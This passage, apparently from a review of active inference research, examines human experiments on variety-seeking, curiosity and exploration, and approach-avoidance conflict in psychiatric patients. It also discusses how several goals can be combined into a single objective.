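The model in the snack study minimised risk, as the theory defines it, but left out the ambiguity term of expected free energy. As with the gamble between A and B, whether the full theory predicts the result depends on where the modeller puts the lottery's randomness.

Suppose a student likes all six snacks equally, so the goal distribution gives each a probability of one sixth. The student chooses between a lottery with one snack and a lottery with four. In one model, winning each snack is a separate state, and the lottery determines which state the student ends up in. In another, "having chosen the four-snack lottery" is a single state that randomly produces one of the four snacks as an observation.

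| Model of the lottery | G for one snack | G for four snacks | Probability of choosing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each snack is a state | 1.79 (all risk) | 0.41 (all risk) | 0.80 |
| The lottery is a state | 1.79 (all risk) | 1.79 (0.41 risk, 1.39 ambiguity) | 0.50 |

When the lottery is a state, ambiguity exactly cancels the preference for entropy, so the active inference agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser. The theory would therefore have fit a result of 50% just as well as the preference for variety that the researchers found.

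The first model is defensible for the snacks, because owning a chocolate bar and owning a bag of crisps are different states of the world, but it is harder to defend for the colours. A coloured square is most naturally an observation, and the theory then predicts no preference for larger sets unless the modeller adds a hidden state for the colour the computer has drawn. The experiments are better evidence that people minimise risk alone, as in the early discrete models of active inference, than that they minimise expected free energy in general.

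Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for entropy as keeping one's options open. In everyday life, people keep their options open so that they can choose later, which is useful even to someone who cares only about reward. The students could not choose later, because chance decided which snack they got. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also say that seeking entropy differs from exploration because it does not aim to reduce uncertainty, but they later conclude that people maximise "epistemic value", which normally means information gain. Entropy and information gain are equal if each snack is a hidden state that the student discovers on winning it. But the students already knew the snacks, and finding out which one they had won taught them nothing they could use in another trial.

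People in both experiments may simply have preferred the side of the screen with more items on it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention this preference as something their theory could explain. But because all the outcomes in a lottery were equally likely, entropy always rose with the number of items. An experimenter could separate the two by giving both lotteries four snacks but different odds. If one snack has a probability of 85% and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is 0.59, compared with 1.39 when all four are equally likely. People who seek entropy should still prefer the lottery with equal odds, while people who just like seeing more items should have no preference.

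### Surprise that makes an outcome worse

Other research suggests that unpredictability makes an option less attractive. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, changed a standard learning model so that surprise lowers the value of whatever a person receives. They cite experiments in which people's frowning muscles tensed after surprising information, and monkeys hesitated to accept food that was better than they expected. In their model, the subjective value of a reward r is

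S = r − d × |r − Q|

where Q is the reward the person expected and d sets how much surprise counts. The person then learns from S instead of r. With d = 0.5, someone who expects 20 cents and gets 40 experiences it as 30. A gamble that pays 0 or 40 cents with equal probability eventually settles at a learned value of 10, although its average payoff is 20. A certain 20 cents is no longer surprising once the person has learned to expect it, so it keeps its full value and the person prefers it to the gamble.

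Sumiya and Katahira fitted the model to two existing datasets. In one, 16 people chose between coloured slot machines, including one that always paid 20 cents and one that offered the gamble just described. In the other, 163 people chose among four options that all paid €250 on average, though their payouts varied by different amounts. The model fitted both datasets better than three others: ordinary reward learning, a model in which the value of money was not proportional to the amount, and a model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises. The estimates of d for the 16 people were clearly positive on average.

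This does not directly contradict the snack experiment, because the two studies use "surprise" for different quantities. Sumiya and Katahira measure the gap between what a person receives and what they expected. If a lottery contains four snacks that a student likes equally, this gap is zero whichever snack comes out, so their model predicts no preference for or against variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues measure how many different things might happen, even if all are equally good. People could enjoy variety among similar snacks and still dislike not knowing how much money they will get.

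However, the results with money do show that the snack results don't establish a general liking for unpredictable outcomes. Active inference can accommodate the money results if the goal distribution favours middling amounts. The agent described earlier would take a guaranteed 20 cents over the gamble between 0 and 40 if the log-probability of 20 cents under its goal distribution were more than 0.69 above the average of the log-probabilities of 0 and 40 cents. A modeller who may choose any goal distribution can therefore explain either a taste for gambles or a dislike of them. The comparison by Sumiya and Katahira didn't include an active inference model, so it doesn't show which explanation fits better.

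### Paying to find out

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, gave people the chance to buy information. Their 25 participants collected apples in an imaginary forest over 120 trials and were paid according to the total. One path always gave six apples. The other gave between zero and 12, with an average of 9.6 in trials with a good context and 2.4 in trials with a bad one. In some trials, participants could pay a ranger one apple to find out the context before choosing a path.

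The task contains two kinds of uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues call novelty and variability. Novelty is uncertainty about how many apples the risky path tends to give in each context, which people can reduce by trying the path. Variability is uncertainty about which context they are currently in, which the ranger can remove. The active inference model has separate weights for the value of reducing novelty, the value of reducing variability, and reward.

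The participants nearly always asked the ranger when they could. When they did not know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often, so they showed no dislike of variability. They almost always took the risky path in the good context. In the bad context, they tried it at first and then mostly switched to the safe path, but some went back to the risky path even late in the experiment. The model did not reproduce these late returns, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be due to forgetting.

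Active inference fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models. One of these learned the values of actions by trial and error, and the other also used a model of the task. Neither had a bonus for exploring. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each parameter fitted to the data. Active inference scored better even though it had five such parameters and the other models had two and three.

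The participants' willingness to ask is weaker evidence for curiosity than it may seem, because asking also raises the average reward. Without information, either path gives six apples on average. Someone who asks can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which gives an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving the ranger one. A reward maximiser who had learned the averages would therefore always ask too. Early choices of the risky path in the bad context are better evidence of curiosity, but someone who doesn't yet know the averages could also expect to gain more apples by testing them.

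The theory defines expected free energy as the sum of two information terms and a reward term, with no extra weights. The winning model has three adjustable weights, set separately for each person, which makes it close to a reinforcement learning model with two exploration bonuses. Its success shows that some incentive to seek information improved the description of these choices. Showing that people weigh information and reward as the theory specifies would require a comparison in which all the weights are fixed at one.

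Zhang and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and estimated where in the brain the signals came from. When people decided whether to ask, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, and the value of reducing variability correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex. When they chose a path, both expected free energy and the value of reducing novelty correlated with activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, further up and to the side. The degree of novelty itself did not correlate significantly with brain activity after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

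These results match the proposed map of the brain only loosely. Hartwig and Peters associate the orbitofrontal cortex with preferred outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues found that activity there correlated with information. In the choice between paths, expected reward and expected free energy correlated with activity in the same middle frontal region, as one would expect because reward is part of expected free energy. The researchers searched the whole brain and reported the regions with the strongest correlations, rather than testing a location named in advance. They acknowledge that only some of these regions remained significant after statistical correction, and that an individual model of each person's head would have made the locations more reliable.

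### The two-step task

In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) tested the theory on existing data from one of the most widely used decision tasks in psychology. In each trial, a person chooses between two starting options. Each option leads to one particular second stage 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. There the person chooses again and either gets a reward or doesn't. In one dataset, the outcome was instead whether the person would later receive an electric shock. The chances of success drift over time, so an option that was poor earlier may have become good and can be worth trying again.

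The standard model for this task is a hybrid of two kinds of reinforcement learning. One repeats actions that were recently rewarded, while the other uses knowledge of where each starting option usually leads. The hybrid has no bonus for exploring. Gijsen and colleagues compared it with active inference on four datasets.

| Dataset | People | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | Active inference |
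| Spaceship | 21 | Active inference |
| Online | 197 | Undecided |
| Shock | 36 | Undecided |

For the Magic Carpet and Spaceship data, the exceedance probability for active inference was above 0.99, and the researchers estimated that it described more than 80% of people better. For the Online and Shock data, the result depended on which standard complexity penalty they used. The Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments gave participants a story that explained why the task worked as it did, and these participants relied more on knowledge of its structure. Active inference therefore did best where people understood the task well, but these datasets contain only 45 of the 278 people.

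Active inference's better fit may have had little to do with curiosity. The two models also learn differently. Reinforcement learning keeps one estimated value for each option, while active inference keeps a probability distribution over each option's chance of success. In the two datasets where active inference fit better, its advantage correlated strongly with how much a person used the structure of the task (0.71 and 0.63). It correlated more weakly and less consistently with a person's estimated interest in information. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate how people learn from how they choose.

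Researchers measured each person's interest in information by estimating λ, the sharpness of their goal distribution. At λ = 0, reward and no reward are equally desirable, and the agent chooses only to gain information. At λ = 1, reward has a goal probability of 0.88, so information still has some influence. The estimates fell into two clusters, one below 1 and one near the upper limit of 10, where information has almost no effect. About half of the participants were sensitive to information gain. Many people in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments also tended to switch to the other starting option after visiting a second stage a few times, as if to check on the alternative. Simulated active inference agents did this much less than people, even with the parameters of the most curious participants.

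### Curiosity that doesn't fade

The forest task and the two-step task can't show what kind of information people seek, because the rival models included no form of curiosity. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms. Participants explored a maze of 61 images by clicking on one of three discs below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth two, three and four Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. At one point on the route, a disc led into a set of 50 images where most clicks led to another of the 50 at random.

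An agent that seeks information gain should lose interest in this random region. Once it has learned that the next image there is unpredictable, it learns hardly anything from another visit. The researchers also arranged the maze so that every participant would in practice find the same goal each time. This goal was worth four francs for some participants, who had nothing better to look for, and two francs for others, who had good reason to search further, although their chance of finding another goal was close to zero.

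The analysis covered 57 people. Those who had found the two-franc goal spent the most time in the random region, and their searches did not get shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some who had found the four-franc goal also kept exploring the region. Being lost does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later draw the entire route to the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four reinforcement learning models that differed only in what made exploration attractive. One gave a bonus for images the person had rarely seen, another for information gain, and another for surprising transitions. The fourth had no bonus but started with optimistic estimates of reward. The bonus for rarely seen images explained the choices best, and information gain came second. The best model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks in the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. It had about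 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers regard it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think.

None of these models was an active inference agent, but the results bear on parts of the theory. The theory explains curiosity by information gain, which predicts that interest fades as people learn. The preference for a wide range of outcomes would persist. If the agent can see which image it is on, a move that leads to any of 50 equally likely images has an entropy of 3.91 nats, however often the agent has made it. An active inference agent with a spread-out goal could therefore keep returning to the random region. Of the four models, the bonus for surprising transitions is closest to this preference, because the average surprisal of the next image is its entropy. It fitted less well than the bonus for rarely seen images. The experiment thus gives some evidence against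 both information gain and the preference for varied outcomes as reasons for exploring, at least when people are looking for rewards in a large and unfamiliar place.

### Have the rivals included an exploration bonus?

For decades, reinforcement learning has had ways to direct exploration. In *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference*, Marković, Goschke and Kiebel (2020) name upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling as the best-known methods. An upper confidence bound is an option's estimated reward plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, so an agent may try an option that looks slightly worse but that it knows less about. One of the reinforcement learning agents on the frozen lake used Thompson sampling.

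None of the three comparisons between active inference and a rival model gave the rival an exploration bonus. In the snack study, the rival was an expected utility model without the entropy term, although the regression allowed for economic risk. Zhang and colleagues used two basic reinforcement learning models, and Gijsen and colleagues used the standard hybrid model. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested exploration bonuses, but only against one another. These studies support the view that people care about more than immediate reward, but they give little reason to prefer active inference to reinforcement learning with a bonus, which would also have had an advantage over the rivals used.

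Another obstacle is that in most tasks people learn only about the option they choose. They choose rewarding options more often, so how much they know about an option is correlated with how rewarding it is. Gijsen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that weakened this correlation by hiding the reward in some trials. It found that people were sensitive to information gain, measured as the expected KL divergence between their old and new beliefs. The model in that experiment resembled active inference, and the result is more direct evidence for this form of curiosity than a better overall model fit would be.

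Reviewers of the field have reached similar judgements. *Prediction in action* calls the support for active inference "fragmentary", because most studies were not designed to distinguish it from competing theories. A 2024 review by Hodson, Mehta and Smith found the evidence for active inference and predictive coding mixed, partly because vague definitions make some claims hard to test. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, emphasise that the theory generates hypotheses about the brain's anatomy and physiology. Even if a hypothesis about where the brain does a calculation were correct, researchers would still need behavioural tests to find out whether expected free energy determines people's choices.

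Changing the size of the rewards could provide such a test, because active inference agents are sensitive to the scale of the payoffs. Suppose a familiar option pays 6 points, while an unfamiliar one is expected to pay 5.5, with an uncertainty of 1 point. An agent that uses an upper confidence bound with a weight of 0.6 values the unfamiliar option at 6.1, so it tries that option. If all payoffs double, the values become 12 and 12.2, and the agent still tries it. Now suppose an active inference agent with a temperature of 1 would gain 0.6 nats of information by trying the unfamiliar option. At first, this outweighs the expected loss of half a point. When the payoffs double, the expected loss grows to a whole point but the information gain stays the same, so the agent switches to the familiar option. People may adjust to a new scale of rewards over time, which would hide the effect, so an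 experimenter would need to mix large and small payoffs from one trial to the next.

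## How do people weigh reward against punishment?

Most of the experiments described so far offered people different amounts of something good. In daily life, an action that brings a reward often also brings harm. *Social approach-avoidance conflict* (2026) gives the example of a presentation at work, which may earn a person recognition but also makes them anxious. Psychologists call this an approach-avoidance conflict, because the person must either accept the harm to get the reward or give up the reward to stay safe. They have long studied it in animals. In the Vogel conflict test, which *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (2023) describes, an animal can get water only by risking an electric shock.

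Approach-avoidance conflict is the best-studied human case of a goal distribution that combines two goals. The modeller scores each outcome's reward and harm separately, adds the scores, and converts the totals into a goal distribution in the usual way. Researchers can use a person's choices to estimate their exchange rate, which is the amount of reward that cancels a given harm.

### The runway task

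Robin Aupperle and colleagues developed a task in which a screen shows a figure above a runway with nine positions. A picture at each end indicates what may happen there. A sun stands for a pleasant image and sound, such as a landscape with wind bells, and a cloud stands for an unpleasant image and sound, such as a scene of violence with screaming. A bar beside each picture shows how many points come with that outcome.

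The participant sets the odds by moving the figure to one of the positions. At either end, the nearer outcome has a 90% chance and the farther one 10%. Each step toward the other end shifts these chances by 10 percentage points, so the middle position gives even odds. The researchers tell participants all the probabilities in advance, so the task requires no learning, and it has no correct answer.

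The task has 60 trials, 12 of each of five types. In the three conflict types, the unpleasant pair comes with 2, 4 or 6 points and the pleasant pair with none. In the fourth type, neither end has points, so the only obvious motive is to avoid the unpleasant pair. In the fifth, both ends are pleasant and one also comes with 2 points.

### From points to choice probabilities

In *Greater decision uncertainty characterizes a transdiagnostic patient sample during approach-avoidance conflict*, Smith, Kirlic and Stewart (2020) fitted an active inference model with two parameters for each person, emotion conflict and decision uncertainty. Emotion conflict is the number of points needed to offset the unpleasant stimulus. Decision uncertainty is a temperature parameter, and higher values mean less consistent choices. The model scores the pleasant stimulus at 0, adds 1 for every point and subtracts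 the person's emotion conflict if the stimulus is unpleasant.

For a person with an emotion conflict of 4 who can win 6 points, the unpleasant outcome scores 6 − 4 = +2 and the safe outcome scores 0. The expected score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the end of the runway nearest the cloud and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 at the opposite end. The expected log-preference therefore differs by 1.6 between the two ends, or 0.2 per step along the runway.

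A softmax turns the nine expected scores into choice probabilities. The software then sharpens the final choice using a setting that Smith and colleagues fixed at 16. This raises each probability to the 16th power and rescales the results, so the effective temperature is roughly the decision uncertainty divided by 16.

| Decision uncertainty | Effective temperature | End nearest the cloud | One step away | Middle | Opposite end |
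|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.96 | 0.04 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the offer falls to 4 points, both outcomes score 0 and every position has a probability of one ninth, whatever the decision uncertainty. At 2 points, the unpleasant outcome scores −2 and the probabilities in the table appear in reverse order. The model therefore predicts that this person will approach the cloud for 6 points and avoid it for 2.

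The task tests the exchange rate, but it hardly tests active inference. *Elevated decision uncertainty and reduced avoidance drives in depression, anxiety and substance use disorders* (Smith, Lavalley and colleagues, 2023) notes that information-seeking plays no crucial role, since participants always know the trial type and their position. It also describes the task as free of ambiguity, which would leave people minimising only risk, in the sense of a KL divergence. But in the paper's model, the outcome remains uncertain even when the position is known. The ambiguity is 0.33 nats at the ends and 0.69 in the middle, and it exactly cancels the entropy in the risk term, as it did for the snack lotteries when the lottery itself was the state. This leaves only the expected score, so an expected utility maximiser with a softmax would make the same choices. If people minimised risk alone, the position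 one step from the cloud in the worked example would be only 0.02 worse than the end, instead of 0.2.

### What held up in 480 new people

The first study had 478 participants. In *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict Predictively Differentiate Between Affective and Substance Use Disorders*, Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) compared them with 480 new participants and preregistered their predictions. Both samples came from the Tulsa 1000 project, which recruited healthy volunteers and people with psychiatric symptoms in Oklahoma. The new sample had 97 healthy people, 208 with depression or an anxiety disorder, and 175 with a substance use disorder, many of whom also had depression or anxiety. The people with substance use disorders came from recovery homes and were abstinent. A year later, 287 of the 480 did the task again.

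| Group | Emotion conflict at first visit | After one year | Decision uncertainty at first visit | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3.53 | 3.75 | 3.96 | 3.22 |
| Depression or anxiety | 2.97 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 3.51 |
| Substance use disorder | 1.69 | 1.75 | 5.26 | 3.63 |

As predicted, both clinical groups had lower emotion conflict values than healthy people, and the differences lasted through the follow-up. On average, healthy participants needed about twice as many points as those with substance use disorders before they would accept the unpleasant stimulus.

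Women accounted for most of this difference. On the logarithmic scale Mehta and colleagues used for their tests, healthy women averaged 1.21, women with depression or anxiety 0.90, and women with substance use disorders 0.41. Men in the same groups averaged 0.72, 0.72 and 0.53, and none of the differences among men was significant. Men were more likely than women to drop out before the second visit, but the men who left had similar scores and symptoms to those who stayed.

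The predictions about decision uncertainty held only partly. Decision uncertainty fell over the year, as expected, and was higher in people with substance use disorders than in those with depression or anxiety. But neither clinical group differed significantly from healthy people once the analysis covered both visits and adjusted for age and sex. In the 2023 paper, which analysed the first visit of the same 480 people, the group difference in decision uncertainty disappeared when Smith and colleagues adjusted for reading scores, a rough measure of general ability, while the difference in emotion conflict remained.

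Decision uncertainty may also have little to do with conflict. In trials with no points on offer, the positions chosen by a typical participant with a substance use disorder had a standard deviation of 1.76, compared with 0.83 for a healthy participant. Inattention would produce the same pattern as doubt about which outcome to prefer. But people with higher decision uncertainty took longer to choose and more often reported that the decisions were difficult, which random button-pressing would not explain.

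Mehta and colleagues then combined the samples to look at individual diagnoses. People with each disorder they tested, from social anxiety to opioid use, had lower emotion conflict than healthy people. Decision uncertainty was higher for most disorders, but not significantly so for generalised anxiety, social anxiety or panic disorder. Many participants had several diagnoses and so counted in several comparisons, which makes the consistency across disorders less impressive.

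The task measures mostly failed to predict the course of illness. In the first sample, several had been related to how symptoms changed over the following year. Only one of these relationships replicated, a weak correlation (−0.14) between the positions participants chose for 2 points and their scores on a questionnaire about sensitivity to threat.

### Why would patients avoid less?

Low emotion conflict is roughly what one would expect in addiction. *Behavior in motivational conflicts is determined by magnitude of potential outcomes* (2025) describes people with substance use disorders as strongly pursuing reward despite its consequences, and people with depression as approaching weakly and giving more weight to negative things. People with depression or anxiety avoided less than healthy people, which is puzzling because clinicians usually see them avoid too much.

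Mehta and colleagues suggest that high emotion conflict may be the healthy response in this task. The points earned participants no extra money, only a total and an award ribbon on the screen at the end of the session. A person who gives up six such points to avoid hearing screaming protects their mood and loses almost nothing. People in the clinical groups may give their feelings less priority, trust them less, or already feel so bad that one more unpleasant picture makes little difference. They may also dislike missing out on points, or collect points because they think the experimenters want them to.

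The trials without points help to separate these explanations, because neither a wish for points nor a wish to please the experimenters by collecting them can explain approaching the cloud on those trials. Participants with substance use disorders still avoided it less than healthy participants did, with average positions of 6.78 and 8.25 on a scale where 9 is farthest from the cloud. They also reported looking away less and making less effort to manage their feelings. This suggests a blunted response to the stimuli, perhaps combined with less consistent choices. The evidence for depression and anxiety is mixed. In the new sample, this group avoided the cloud almost as much as healthy participants when there were no points (8.01) and differed from them only when points were offered, which would fit an explanation based on reward. In the first sample, however, they avoided it less than healthy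 participants even without points.

The model works only if people find points rewarding in themselves. Smith and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies in which people behaved similarly in paid and unpaid versions of the task. *Test–retest reliability of approach-avoidance conflict decision-making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* (2021) used a version for brain scanners that replaced the points with real money, in amounts of 0, 2, 4 or 6 US cents. These amounts are so small that similar results would not show how people behave when the reward matters to them.

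### Does each person have one exchange rate?

The model assumes that six points are worth exactly three times as much as two. The average choices are only a weak test of this, because the size of the offer made so little difference to them. In the appendix to their 2023 paper, Smith and colleagues report the average position healthy participants chose on a runway numbered 1 to 9, where 9 is the end with the points. It was 5.75 for 2 points, 6.13 for 4 and 6.35 for 6. The rise of 0.6 between the smallest and largest offers is equivalent to fewer than one in ten healthy participants moving from one end of the runway to the other.

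Choices varied far more between people than within one person. The average positions of healthy participants had a standard deviation of about 3, while one person's choices for the same offer typically varied by about 1. Many participants seem to have picked one end of the range and stayed near it. This is consistent with their self-reports, as emotion conflict had a correlation of 0.72 with agreement that "I always tried to move all the way away" from the unpleasant stimulus. Someone who follows a rule such as "always take the points" doesn't need an exchange rate between points and unpleasant stimuli. The model can still describe that person with an emotion conflict below 2, but several values below 2 will fit the conflict trials about equally well. The estimate then depends on the other trials and on the fitting method, which starts from a value of 2 and penalises moving away from it.

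In all three groups, raising the offer from 2 to 4 points changed people's behaviour more than raising it from 4 to 6. This would happen if people valued each extra point less than the one before, but a linear model could also produce it if more people had exchange rates between 2 and 4 than between 4 and 6.

The model also cannot be used to distinguish a person who minds the unpleasant stimulus from one who doesn't care about points. In the 2020 study, Smith and colleagues tried adding a third parameter for the value of a point, but could not recover it reliably from simulated choices. Rescaling every score has the same effect as changing the temperature, so researchers can infer only the ratio between the unpleasantness of the stimulus and the value of a point. The "reduced avoidance" in the clinical groups could therefore equally be an increased liking for points.

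The exchange rate may also change during the task. Suppose a person needs 3 points to offset the stimulus at the start and 5 points at the end, once they are tired of the screaming. Offered 4 points, they will approach early on and avoid later. In a model with one fixed rate, this consistent change would appear as decision uncertainty. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) found that people persist with the goal of avoiding punishment when learning in tasks with several goals (*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*). If people keep this goal after pursuing it, the weight they give to harm depends on what they have just been doing.

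In some situations, people can't weigh reward against punishment at a fixed rate. *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* (2026) uses a task based on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which people collect dots in a corridor while a ghost moves back and forth at the far end. The closer they come, the more likely the ghost is to attack. If it catches them, they lose one of three lives and all the points from that round, so the more dots they have collected, the more they lose.

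### Models that don't use active inference

Pedersen, Ironside and colleagues (2021) used a drift diffusion model in *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder*. The model treats a decision as a running total that starts somewhere between an "approach" boundary and an "avoid" boundary. Evidence and random noise push the total up or down, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. Choices are fast and consistent when the evidence is strong, and slow and careful when the boundaries are far apart.

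Participants accepted or rejected 105 offers of points combined with an unpleasant picture and sound. The number of points and the unpleasantness varied from trial to trial. The model fitted better when reward counted logarithmically rather than linearly. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 points has the same effect as going from 4 to 8. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption that points count linearly, though it comes from a different task.

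The model is also fitted to how long each decision takes, so it can estimate how strongly reward and harm each affect a person, instead of only their ratio. The 18 women with depression were less sensitive to reward than the 24 healthy women, and they started closer to the "avoid" boundary. Among the 10 patients and 17 healthy women who returned six months later, the patients were again less sensitive to reward.

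These results are inconsistent with those from the runway. If points matter less to people with depression, those people should need more points to accept the same harm, and their emotion conflict should be higher, but Mehta and colleagues found it to be lower. Pedersen and colleagues studied far fewer people, all of them women, and none of the patients were on medication. The Tulsa sample was larger and more varied, but its task had only one level of unpleasantness and three sizes of reward for accepting it. How depression changes the exchange rate remains unclear from both studies, and the runway result is harder to interpret because it depends on a ratio.

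Other researchers object to telling people the odds. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023) argues that choosing between explicit offers is a different computation from learning, as a rat does, that a lever brings both food and shocks. In its own task, people learn over 200 trials which option brings money and which brings a scream. People can then also differ in how fast they learn from each outcome. *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning in a Complex Approach-Avoidance Conflict Task* (2025) cites three studies in which separate learning rates for reward and punishment helped to explain behaviour. Suppose a person values a reward at +1 and a punishment at −1, but moves their estimate 10% of the way towards each reward and 50% of the way towards each punishment. After one trial that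 brings both, the learned value is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the person avoids the option although the two outcomes matter equally to them. The runway task rules out this explanation by stating the odds, so it measures preference more cleanly but covers less of what makes people avoid things in life.

Allowing for individual exchange rates is useful whichever theory one prefers. An offer of 4 points creates the greatest possible conflict for someone with an emotion conflict of 4 and hardly any for someone with an emotion conflict of zero. Zorowitz, Rockhill and colleagues (2019), in *The Neural Basis of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, note that brain-imaging studies had generally neglected such differences, which may be one reason they disagreed about where in the brain conflict is processed. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the conflict on each trial separately for each of 28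 participants. They used Bayesian inference as a statistical method, without claiming that people decide this way.

### How stable are the measures?

A measure of someone's exchange rate is useful to a clinician only if it stays about the same when the person has not changed. The studies report an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the differences between people are identical on both occasions and close to 0 if the first score does not predict the second. It is not affected by changes that everyone shares, such as the general fall in decision uncertainty. By a common convention, values above 0.4 are fair and those above 0.6 are good.

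| Sample and interval | Emotion conflict | Decision uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 healthy people, 2–3 weeks | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| First sample, one year | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| New sample, one year | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The figures for the first sample and the 30 healthy people come from *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* (Smith, Kirlic and colleagues, 2021). Emotion conflict is fairly stable, especially over a few weeks. Decision uncertainty is only moderately stable even over that period, so something other than a lasting trait must account for much of its variation. The fitting procedure probably isn't the cause. When Smith and colleagues simulated choices with known parameter values, their estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true decision uncertainty and 0.90 with the true emotion conflict. But this test assumes that people choose as the model does,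 so it cannot detect errors that arise when they don't.

Mehta and colleagues know of no other computational model whose measures researchers have tested for reliability over a comparable period. Most studies cover days or weeks. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026), for example, found that two of its parameters, a person's baseline mood and how much feedback affects mood, showed strong stability over two weeks.

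### Can the numbers identify a diagnosis?

Mehta and colleagues left out the healthy participants, trained machine-learning algorithms to sort the others by diagnosis, and tested the algorithms on participants not used in training. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the proportions classified correctly in each of the two groups, so guessing scores 0.5. Using emotion conflict, decision uncertainty, age and sex, the best algorithm scored 0.71 at separating people who had only depression or anxiety from people who had only a substance use disorder. The score was 0.51 without emotion conflict, 0.59 without decision uncertainty, and 0.47 with age and sex alone. Balanced accuracy was also above 0.688 for detecting either kind of disorder in people who might have both, and it was 0.64 for telling people with both kinds from people with one.

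These results are well above chance but too weak for diagnosing individuals. The comparison that scored 0.71 involved 320 people with only depression or anxiety and 51 with only a substance use disorder. The algorithm correctly classified 76% of one group and 67% of the other. Whichever group had the higher figure, fewer than a third of the people it labelled as having only a substance use disorder would have been labelled correctly, because it misclassified more than twice as many of the 320 as it correctly classified of the 51.

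The algorithm also used measurements from both visits, so a clinic would have to wait a year for the second set. Mehta and colleagues did not test an algorithm that used each person's average position on the runway instead of the fitted parameters, so it is unclear how much the model improves accuracy beyond what those positions alone would provide.

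## Can several goals be put into one objective function?

The model of the runway task gave separate scores to the points and the unpleasantness of each outcome, then added them. Modellers combine goals this way in most applications. The goal distribution is the exponential of the scores, so adding the scores (or energies) of two goals multiplies their distributions. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), a paper on image generation, credits the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2002 multiplied the distributions of several weak models, or "experts", to make a stronger one.

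Suppose a bird can feed on an open lawn, beside a hedge or in a thicket. The sites score 2, 1 and 0 for food and 0, 1.5 and 2 for safety. At a temperature of 1, the distributions are as follows.

| Site | Food goal | Safety goal | Multiplied | Mixed half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.665 | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.371 |
| Hedge | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.452 | 0.296 |
| Thicket | 0.090 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0.332 |

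Multiplying gives the same result as a softmax of the total scores, which are 2, 2.5 and 2. The hedge comes first because it does fairly well on both goals. Mixing, which averages the two probabilities, puts the hedge last because neither goal ranks it highest. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat multiplying as the counterpart of "and", and mixing as that of "or". A very low probability under one goal is enough to make the product low, while a high probability under one goal is enough to make the mixture high.

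A mixture suits a group whose members want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers crossing a grid, some of whom preferred grass and others rocks. They modelled the routes as a mixture of two distributions, whereas a product would have described a single traveller who wanted both at once.

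Mixing distributions requires more care with constants than multiplying them. Adding 1 to every food score changes neither the food distribution nor the product. But if the modeller adds up the exponentials of the scores without first dividing each set by its total, adding 1 raises the food goal's share of the mixture from 46% to 70%. In an example by Dai and Du, skipping this division gives the broader of two distributions 72% of the weight instead of half.

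Multiplying the goals' probabilities can count a preference twice. Suppose the bird dislikes long flights and the modeller builds this into both goals, so that each makes a distant site half as probable as a near one. Their product makes it a quarter as probable. Dai and Du correct for this in learned energies by subtracting the shared part from each component and adding it back once.

Active inference programs often attach each goal to its own group of observations. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) adds up the risk and ambiguity of all the groups. In such a model, a uniform goal distribution can make the agent seek variety, as in the snack lotteries, so it does not express indifference. To express indifference, the 2022 framework sets the goal distribution equal to the agent's predictions, which makes the risk zero for every plan.

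### Units and weights

A modeller can weight each energy before adding them. The total w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ corresponds to the product (p₁^w₁)(p₂^w₂), so each weight acts as an inverse temperature for its own goal.

The right weights depend on the units. Suppose a courier can take a 30-minute route and break two items, or a 50-minute route and break none. Adding minutes to breakages gives 32 and 50, so the fast route wins. If the modeller measures time in hours, the totals are 2.5 and 0.83, and the careful route wins. Equal weights treat a breakage as equivalent to one minute of delay in the first case and sixty in the second, so they are not neutral. Somebody has to decide how much a breakage matters, and the fast route is better only if it matters less than ten minutes of delay.

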